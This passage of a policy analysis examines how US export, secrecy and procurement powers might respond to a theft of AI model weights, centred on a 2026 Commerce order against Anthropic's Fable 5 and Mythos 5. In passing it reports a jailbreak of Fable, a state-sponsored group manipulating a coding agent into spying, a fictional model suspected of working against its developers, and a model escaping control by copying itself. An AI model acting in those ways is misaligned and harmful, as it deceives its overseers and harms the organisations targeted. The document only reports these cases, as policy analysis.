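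Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Many accounts say that the administration rescinded it then, but GAO found a year later that it was still legally in effect. BIS did not formally remove the entry for weights until November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. After a theft, officials would therefore have to write a new control or send letters. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests using a temporary category that BIS keeps for items not yet on its list.

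None of these powers would stop spies, because they would steal the weights without applying for a license. A new control on weights would mainly restrict the company that was robbed and its American competitors, by limiting their foreign staff, foreign partners and use of data centers abroad.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave the closely related Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks. Fable had extra safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. The company was already fighting the administration. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

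At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by the company. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone.

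Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found for Fable. Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned the White House. Officials were reportedly also concerned about unauthorized Chinese access (Nolan's *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)).

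The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it could turn Fable into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a company suing over the order. But the government published no evidence to rebut Anthropic's main point, and if weaker models could do the same thing, turning off Fable protected very little.

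On June 26 Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and did the same for Anthropic's foreign employees. His letter did not mention Fable. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the filter.

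In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

The episode is hard to classify as either safety regulation or security policy. The government used a power meant for foreign threats to make a company improve its safeguards and accept more testing, both of which safety advocates want. But it published neither its evidence nor a standard that other companies could follow. If a theft led to more orders like this one, some safety work would continue, but outsiders would find it much harder to check.

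### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only an answer crosses the border. The June order treated this as an export. Lawyers have disputed that ever since, and the outcome determines how much of an AI company's business BIS can shut down without Congress.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license if an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners. Four House members, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the interagency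 and public notice process that the law requires for emerging technology. Kessler told Congress in July that "is informed" letters don't need an interagency review.

The most detailed case against the order is Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The deemed export rules also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export.

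The department could answer that the risk of distillation makes AI different. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because people can also recover source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat sharing object code with a foreigner as a deemed export.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. But this would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and whether they could was in dispute. The argument also fits poorly with Lutnick's letter, which named the models rather than their answers.

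The House seems to have thought BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. The vote isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power an agency may already have. Still, the critics have the better argument about ordinary users.

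The government's case for controlling the weights themselves is much stronger. According to both the Harvard essay and Rozenshtein, giving a foreign national access to weights probably does release technology. After a theft, an order that limited which foreign employees could handle weights would be easier to defend in court than the June order was.

No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once the controls ended. Anthropic chose to negotiate. A future challenger would have trouble because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that the department exceeded its authority. The constitutional claims are uncertain too. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes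 that it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

Sanctions law would be a weaker alternative. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers more kinds of transactions, but it exempts "informational materials," an exemption that helped defeat Trump's TikTok bans in 2020.

### A crackdown without a theft

The June order, the most forceful federal action so far against an AI model, came before the public had learned of any successful foreign spying against Anthropic. Officials may have worried in private about Chinese access, and the models' hacking skills had alarmed them since April. The order supports the Paris School's expectation that security measures spread even without a scandal. It also means that if a similar order followed a theft, nobody could safely assume that the theft had caused it.

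The department acted against Anthropic, an American developer, within days of Fable's release. But as of July 2026 it had added no organization to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. Restricting Anthropic did not require confronting Beijing or publicly proving what China had done. After a theft, the fastest measures might therefore target the company whose model was stolen.

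BIS released a new export rule in November, 18 days after newspapers first reported the Nvidia spying scandal. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The executive branch responded much faster than it had to the distillation accusations, though the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the rule as "long-awaited."

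The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. It avoids part of the dispute over remote use, because BIS controls where the chips go and what their owners do with them. After a theft, officials could use it to stop a Chinese company from running the stolen weights on rented chips abroad. But the rule applies only above the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips in one data center or a group of linked data centers, so a small hacking operation could stay below the limit.

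The same rule, part of the government's response to a spying scandal about chips, also removed the Biden-era entry for model weights. That entry was the only export control written for weights, but BIS had never enforced it, so removing it had little immediate effect. A theft of weights would give officials an obvious reason to bring it back.

### Secrecy and private research

The president could not simply declare a company's model a state secret. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama issued in 2009, sets the main rules on classification. An official may classify information only if the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it. The official must also expect that disclosure would damage national security. Weights that a company trained with its own money, on its own computers, don't meet the first condition.

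A president could rewrite the order without Congress, but an executive order on secrecy mainly binds the executive branch. When private citizens have a legal duty to keep government secrets, it is usually because they signed an agreement, took a classified contract or fall under a statute. Extending classification to purely commercial research would almost certainly need a new law, which companies and researchers could challenge under the First Amendment.

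Contracts would be an easier route to classification. If an intelligence agency paid a developer to train a model on secret data, the government could classify the model and allow only cleared staff to work on it. Officials can also classify what they learn about a commercial model, so after a theft the government could classify its own test results while the model stayed on sale. The June 2 executive order already calls for a classified process to decide which models are capable enough for government review.

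The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government another secrecy power. If a defense agency thinks that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. It can cover an invention the government didn't fund, though the inventor may ask for compensation. Several thousand such orders are in force. But the government can issue one only if someone applies for a patent, and AI companies protect their weights and best training methods as trade secrets instead.

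Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the idea that private knowledge starts out unrestricted. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. Lawyers call such knowledge "born secret." In 1979 the government used the law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

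This rule doesn't extend to AI because Congress applied it only to information about nuclear weapons. Model weights are not such information, though a model's detailed instructions for building a warhead might be. Congress could write a similar law for AI, but it would be much harder to apply because private companies developed modern AI and researchers around the world have published many of the methods. In 1946, by contrast, the government had built almost the entire American nuclear program, and few people outside it needed the knowledge.

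### Orders, contracts and ownership

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill defense orders before other orders. The president can also lend money or buy goods to expand production. The act also lets the government collect information from industry. In 2023, Biden used this power to require AI developers to report, among other things, how they protected their weights. After a theft, a president could ask for the same reports within days, or give AI companies priority for security equipment. But the loans and purchases need money from Congress, and most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

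Federal contracts offer a quicker way to influence companies that want the government's business. The Pentagon could refuse to buy a model unless its developer met a security standard. It went further in its dispute with Anthropic, designating the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. In August 2026 a federal judge threw out one designation and Hegseth's directive, partly for violating the company's constitutional rights. In September an appeals court upheld the other designation, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026).

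Losing the contract would barely hurt a large developer. The Pentagon had promised Anthropic up to $200 million, while the company said in May that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. The greater danger was that other customers would leave, and the August ruling limited the government's power to force them to do so.

The government has also begun to take shares in companies. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of Intel, the chipmaker, mostly by converting grants that Intel had expected to receive. Intel was struggling and had reason to agree. The leading AI developers don't need the money as badly, and Congress would have to fund a large stake. Officials could still bargain with export licenses, as they did in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to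 sell there.

The Genesis Mission may be the most likely starting point for a larger program. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to combine the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data into a system for AI research, and the department has signed up AI companies as partners. The order already requires outside partners to follow rules on security, secrecy and exports. After a theft, the president could offer developers space at the national laboratories for their most valuable models. The laboratories have guards, cleared staff and experience protecting secrets, but they include Los Alamos, the site of the Wen Ho Lee affair, so moving the weights to them would not remove the risk of spying. Moving a frontier company's work to the laboratories would also require far more computing power and money than an executive order can provide.

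### Mandatory security for model weights

A rule that made companies protect their weights would appeal both to people who want to beat China and to people who fear the technology itself. The June episode illustrates the safety argument. Anthropic could turn Fable off within hours and later add a better filter because it controlled every copy. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen a copy, it could have kept using the model after the order cut off Anthropic's customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes a similar point about published weights, which their developers can no longer control. Strong protection could also help stop a model that had escaped human control from copying itself to another computer.

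The two aims can still conflict. Rozenshtein warns that a strict control on weights could keep foreign researchers from fixing the problems that worry the government. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) similarly criticizes cutting off foreign governments' AI safety institutes, which help test models. A security rule written only to keep foreigners out could make models less safe, even if it made them harder to steal.

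Several people want binding rules, but they disagree about the form. Arnold's plan relies on classification and federal vetting. Lohn would attach conditions to federal help, which wouldn't cover a company that didn't want any. In 2024, RAND published a scale of five security levels, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. RAND thought companies could not reach that level without government help, so a law demanding it immediately would be impossible to obey.

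The executive branch could do part of this alone. BIS could require a license before any foreign employee worked with frontier weights, then exempt companies that met a security standard. The diffusion rule similarly gave foreign organizations easier access to American AI if they accepted "certain safety and security mitigations" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Most companies would probably comply to keep their foreign employees. But a later administration could stop enforcing the requirement with a press release, as happened with the diffusion rule in 2025.

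Only Congress could create a lasting duty to protect weights that covered every frontier developer, or a clear power to withdraw a dangerous model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a power two days before the June order, together with mandatory outside testing for risks that include hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure and court review. Congress could combine either proposal with a duty to protect weights. If it passed only the security duty after a theft, Commerce could still order a model offline by private letter, at least until a court ruled against it.

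## Forecasts and scenarios of a theft

Several writers have described how Washington might take control of advanced AI, and some included a Chinese theft of weights in their scenarios. Most wrote before 2026, so some of their expectations can be compared with what happened.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "IV. The Project", part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI usually means AI that can do most knowledge work at least as well as people. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, without necessarily being nationalized. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions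 of dollars for chips and power.

Aschenbrenner thought the discovery of Chinese spies in the AI companies was fairly likely to help trigger the change he expected, because every member of Congress would have a strong opinion about it. He compared that change to the spring of 2020, when officials played down Covid until it was close and Congress then appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. But Covid threatened voters directly, which a theft of weights might not do for months. Members of Congress also had strong opinions about the theft of federal personnel files in 2015, but they did little in response.

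He wrote that safety regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but that no bureaucracy could keep up once AI systems were speeding up their own development. The project's leaders would handle safety instead, for example by deciding whether to delay a training run. This would displace public rules but keep some safety work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project keep checking whether it can control systems smarter than humans and stay able to abandon rapid development. If the project were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was following that advice.

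In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the harm from a theft depends on when it happens. Losing GPT-4 would not have mattered much, but a stolen model that could automate AI research might let China catch up almost immediately. American developers could use part of a one- or two-year lead to work on safety, but a lead of a month or two would be too short for that. By shrinking the lead, a theft could make AI less safe even if no rules changed.

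Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI has since advanced so fast that the technical part of the forecast now looks stronger than the political part.

### The theft in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By early 2027, its unreleased model, Agent-2, has tripled the speed of the company's research and can hack almost as well as the best humans. OpenBrain shows the model to officials in February. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, but the president listens to advisers from the tech industry and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract.

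Chinese spies then steal the weights. Using an insider's credentials, they copy about 4 percent of the file from each of roughly 25 servers, and they finish in under two hours. The company detects the theft and tells the White House, which responds in stages:

- In February it adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, mainly to prevent another theft. It also orders cyberattacks on China's leading AI company, which do little damage.
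- In May everyone working on OpenBrain's models has to get a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their roles. So do some employees who sympathize with AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers.
- In August it tightens chip export controls and wiretaps employees. It also plans how it could use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the data centers of weaker American companies.

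The president acts this way because he believes the alternative is a catastrophic defeat by China. OpenBrain cooperates because only the White House could stop it. According to a note in the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, Congress and the courts are too slow, divided, deferential or poorly informed to do so. A friendly president could also help the company by slowing its competitors and overriding state laws. Of the 50 officials who know what Agent-2 can do, only five work for the AI Safety Institute.

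The story never mentions the public learning of the theft, at least before it splits into two alternative endings, so it doesn't explore what a publicized theft would do. The secret theft leads to vetting and secrecy. The public does learn of a safety failure in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo by OpenBrain researchers who suspect a newer model of working against them. In response, Congress issues subpoenas and the White House sets up a joint committee to oversee the company.

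AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario, includes a similar theft. In it, the White House puts security staff into three American companies instead of one, and a new law comes only after deaths linked to an AI. The scenario adds little independent support because its author worked with the AI 2027 team.

Both scenarios give the president a lot of control over events. A real president would have trouble overriding state AI laws as a favor to a company, because Congress would have to agree, and the Senate overwhelmingly refused to in 2025.

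### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials, companies or foreign governments and decide how to respond to an invented crisis. The AI 2027 team drew on about 25 of these exercises. No published exercise seems to start from stolen weights and record what the players did next. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of whether the federal government could detect and respond to such threats, includes a scenario in which a foreign state steals a powerful model from an American developer, but it does not record a game.

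RAND has run 52 sessions using nine AI crises, according to Rich Girven. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario without a theft. Players advised the president after hearing that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. They then learned that an American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support.

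Players who worried mostly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. This fits the prediction that the measures people want depend on what they think is in danger, though some players may have chosen a measure first and found a reason for it later. Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, which are forms of industrial policy. The main findings don't cover domestic safety rules.

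Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues studied Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development, using the experience of the people who ran it. Spying and cyberwarfare were widespread in the game, and players found it hard to cooperate. If players expect spying from the start, a theft may shock them less than it would the public.

The AI 2027 team also runs its scenario as a game, so that players can look for other endings (*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*). Someone who played two versions found that the results depended heavily on the starting assumptions. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and humanity won easily. In the second, China's government had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily.

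Results like these can't show how likely an outcome is, because the designers decide who takes part and what each side wants. RAND's sessions last two hours, which is too short to play out a lawsuit or a committee vote. Each detail added to a written scenario makes it more vivid but less likely to come true as a whole. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their scenario one of many possible futures and say their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. Kokotajlo has some record of forecasting policy. In August 2021 he predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, which the United States imposed in October 2022, though he got many other things wrong.

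Scenarios are more useful for finding options and hidden assumptions. Few people had probably considered that a president might take data centers from one AI company and give them to another. Dismissing that possibility requires explaining who would stop it, and Congress could start by examining the wording of the Defense Production Act.

### Leicht's barriers

In March 2025 the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed that great powers deter one another from building destabilizing AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They opposed an American crash program like Aschenbrenner's because it could provoke China. But they assumed that security agencies would soon play a leading role in AI.

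A week later Anton Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, challenged that assumption. He gave three main reasons to expect a slower process:

1. AI makes money, so private investors already pay for its development. The atomic bomb had no such market and needed government money. A government takeover of AI might scare investors away and weaken the competition that had put American companies ahead.
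2. Training runs, data centers and stakes in AI companies are very expensive, and Washington had little appetite for new spending.
3. The people in Trump's coalition who cared most about AI wanted the government to leave the industry alone.

Leicht also pointed to Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing capacity for OpenAI. Trump could easily have presented it as a military victory, but he talked almost entirely about its civilian benefits and risks.

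Many people thought a security takeover was inevitable despite these barriers, and Leicht suggested that some of them would benefit from one. Leading AI companies could shut out new competitors, defense firms could win contracts, and safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product. Other people then adapt their work to the trend they expect, which helps create it.

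*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) states that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" and discusses how to set up and secure a national project. It also credits Aschenbrenner's essays with making the idea of such a project mainstream. The claim about spies may be true, but widespread talk of a government project is not evidence that one is needed or coming.

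Leicht conceded that an external shock could overcome the barriers, and a publicized theft is an obvious candidate. A theft would probably weaken the third barrier most, since people who want the government to leave AI companies alone would have to explain how the companies lost a model to China. It would weaken the first two much less, because data centers would cost as much as before and private investors might still be willing to pay for them.

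### Futerman and the replies

Gideon Futerman, who writes about risks to humanity, argued in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the dangerous race he claimed to predict. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essays and six of "humanity". He cited Sears's finding that great powers neglect shared dangers when they mainly fear each other, and warned that this language would make safety testing look like a distraction. He also warned that it would lead to decisions being made in secret, where officials could sideline safety researchers as they had sidelined some atomic scientists. But he thought that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of weights were useful, and that governments could adopt them through ordinary politics.

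Aschenbrenner thought a lead over China could allow about six extra months of safety research at the critical moment. Futerman doubted that a government in a race would ever slow down to use its lead. He noted that the United States continued the Manhattan Project after Germany's bomb program had failed, and later raced to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

Some readers replied that military and economic incentives may matter as much as language, or more. On this view, the US and China would compete over AI whatever anyone wrote, and Aschenbrenner only described an existing rivalry. Futerman's word counts can't answer this objection because they measure what Aschenbrenner wrote, not its effects. But rivalry alone doesn't explain policy either, because it continued while Trump loosened chip controls in 2025 and congressional leaders backed tighter ones a year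 later.

Another reply was that the national framing might be the only one that could persuade Republicans. Futerman answered that Republicans also care about other things and that national security has a poor record of dealing with shared dangers. The June 2026 order against Anthropic gives some support to the case for the national framing, because the order led to better safeguards even though it came from an administration that opposed state safety laws.

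One sympathetic reader suggested that security concerns after September 11, 2001, held back internet privacy regulation in the United States, which would be a precedent for displacement. The Federal Trade Commission had asked Congress for an online privacy law in May 2000, and its new chairman dropped the request in October 2001. He came in with a new administration, so he might have dropped it anyway. Still, this episode is closer to displacement than anything in the Huawei or TikTok cases.

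### The forecasts in December 2026

| Expectation | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Hacking is the ability that most interests officials (*AI 2027*) | Held by spring 2026 |
| A developer keeps its best model from the public in early 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Happened early, with Mythos in April 2026 |
| AI companies merge into a government-led project by 2028 (Situational Awareness) | No merger yet, but the deadline has not passed |
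| Private investors keep paying for frontier AI (Leicht) | Held |
| Politics discourages heavy intervention in AI companies (Leicht) | Failed in June 2026 |
| National security language pushes safety rules aside (Futerman) | Not in the states; unclear in Washington |

Leicht's forecast about intervention failed partly because he underestimated the security value of ordinary AI progress, which he thought was small compared with its economic value. But Lohn told the commission on China that in 2025 the company XBow topped a ranking of people and firms that find software flaws for rewards. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent into spying on about thirty organizations (*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026)). The group needed only access to the model to do this, not its weights.

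Leicht and Aschenbrenner also thought of government control mainly as something Washington would have to pay for, through contracts, data centers or ownership. Neither discussed an export control letter like the June order, which cost the government almost nothing. Leicht warned that security control is irreversible, but the Commerce Department soon withdrew the order. The warning may apply better where Congress has written the controls into law, as it did with satellites.

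Unlike the White House in *AI 2027*, which protects the leading American company, the real one fought Anthropic in court and shut off its models. It also wanted a deal with Beijing. Three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi, it accused Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation. The Next Web interpreted the accusation as a bargaining chip as well as a defense of national security. A president might also bargain with news of stolen weights, agreeing to drop some penalties in exchange for concessions.

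Congress has also been more active than these forecasts suggested. In *AI 2027*, it has little effect on events until October 2027, after the leak. By December 2026, Congress was pressing for tighter chip controls than the president wanted. If a theft happened in February 2027, as in the scenario, Democrats would have controlled both houses for about a month and could subpoena the company and the White House as soon as the news came out.

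## Who would gain and lose influence

A theft of weights could change whose advice the president takes, which companies get contracts and who gets blamed, even if it changed few laws. Influence over AI policy shifted several times in 2026 without any announced theft, and those shifts are the best guide to who could take advantage of one.

### Commerce, the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon

By June 2026 David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the technology investors who had shaped Trump's AI policy, were stepping back. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that influence was shifting to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser who wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Lutnick benefited from the order against Anthropic's models. People had reportedly doubted his grasp of his department's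 jurisdiction, but within a week of signing the letter he stood beside Trump at the G7 summit.

Sacks kept some of his influence. In May, hours before Trump was due to sign a stronger draft of the AI executive order, he rejected it, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

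A theft would probably increase the Commerce Department's influence again, because the department can restrict a model by letter within hours. But in 1998 Congress took satellite licensing away from Commerce, which many members thought too friendly to exporters. If a thief ran a stolen model on chips that Commerce had let Nvidia sell to China, members might want to take AI licensing away too.

The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's secret networks, has gained a more settled role. Under the June 2 executive order, its director uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models." Developers can decline the review that follows but not the test itself, and the government may not tell them the test's result (Breaking Defense, 2026). In August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta,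 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that by December the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowing them.

After a theft, the NSA could argue that only a spy agency knows how to stop spies. Critics could reply that the NSA was already working with the companies and had failed to prevent the theft. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports that cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, had gutted federal security teams, so the NSA might also lack help from other agencies.

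Trump's reorganization ended up favoring the intelligence agencies, though it didn't start that way. On September 19, a week after the heads of the leading AI companies had agreed that development should slow down, he announced an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force. He promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and said that existing courts could handle wrongdoing (Ma, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, 2026). The announcement surprised his advisers, and he was trying to recast people who wanted a slowdown as "doomers" (Curi, *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*, 2026). Nobody outside the White House knew what the force would do, and creating a new branch of the armed forces would require an act of Congress (ABC News, *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'*, 2026).

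Two weeks later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that seems to have replaced the AI Force. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Bessent. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly helped Clayton get the job. But Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Trump described the group's purpose in largely economic terms. A theft would give Clayton a reason to turn the group toward security, but it would also have happened while he was responsible for American counterintelligence.

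The Pentagon would gain influence mainly through its purchases. It could pay a developer to build a classified model or make security a condition of its contracts. Its dispute with Anthropic shows the limits of this influence, since a judge stopped the Pentagon from pressing other contractors to drop the company. Larger programs would need money from Congress.

### The federal testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, lost influence in 2026 as the NSA gained it. The center's new name gave little indication of this change. Britain had also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their testing agreements to match CAISI's directives, and the center went on to complete more than 40 evaluations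 of models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

The center's more serious losses came later. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over the center. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In June officials told the center to pause its public reports while they carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on the *Wall Street Journal*.

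Members of both parties objected. In a letter to the White House, the office of Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked that CAISI be free to publish and to work alongside the NSA. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, asked Lutnick to explain the departures and the missing reports. The pause was not complete, since CAISI and the British institute had published an assessment of Kimi K3 in July, which Khanna's letter cites.

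A theft would give the White House another reason for secrecy, because a public report on the stolen model's hacking skills would also show the thief what the copy could do. But the government would urgently need people who could test the model, as it needed CAISI to check Anthropic's new filter in June. CAISI could therefore keep its testing work but lose its public role.

### Congress, the states and the courts

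Congressional committees would gain influence quickly, because they can question a company without passing a law, as they did with Nvidia. The intelligence, foreign affairs and armed services committees would probably gain more than those that oversee commerce and science, because they receive classified briefings and the armed services committees write the annual defense bill, which usually passes. A general AI safety bill would have to compete for Congress's time with a bill written by other committees.

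Democratic chairs could still use concerns about China to argue for federal AI testing. In his letter, Khanna defends such testing partly because Chinese models may spread propaganda and help hackers. In January, he will have more power to press this argument for a testing center.

State legislatures would be more at risk of losing influence. Supporters of federal control could argue that fifty states should not regulate a technology that foreign spies are stealing, and state officials usually lack the clearances to see the evidence. States already face pressure without a theft. In June a bipartisan draft in Congress would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But the Senate's refusal to override state laws in 2025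 shows how hard such a measure is to pass, and a theft would not reduce support within Illinois for the state's audits.

Judges usually defer to the government on foreign threats, as they did in the TikTok case. They were less deferential when the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic, an American company. The courts' influence would depend heavily on whether anyone sued and saw the lawsuit through, which nobody did over the June export order. A developer whose weights had been stolen would have even more reason to settle if it needed the government's help.

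### The robbed company and its competitors

After a theft, the leading AI companies could gain public money for security and a larger role in government decisions. The June order lets developers and officials jointly choose "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models, and A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing them. New security requirements would also be much easier to meet for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue than for a new competitor.

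The company that lost the weights would probably do worse than the others, at least for a while. Congress would ask whether it had been careless, and the government could restrict its foreign staff. Foreign customers might leave if they expected Washington to cut them off. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that after the June order Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said relying on a single option was never a good idea. It also reports that the research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using, and that Gartner expected more such interventions. The article quotes Leicht, who expected some foreign customers to keep Chinese open models as a backup but thought no other country was close to matching American data centers or chip production.

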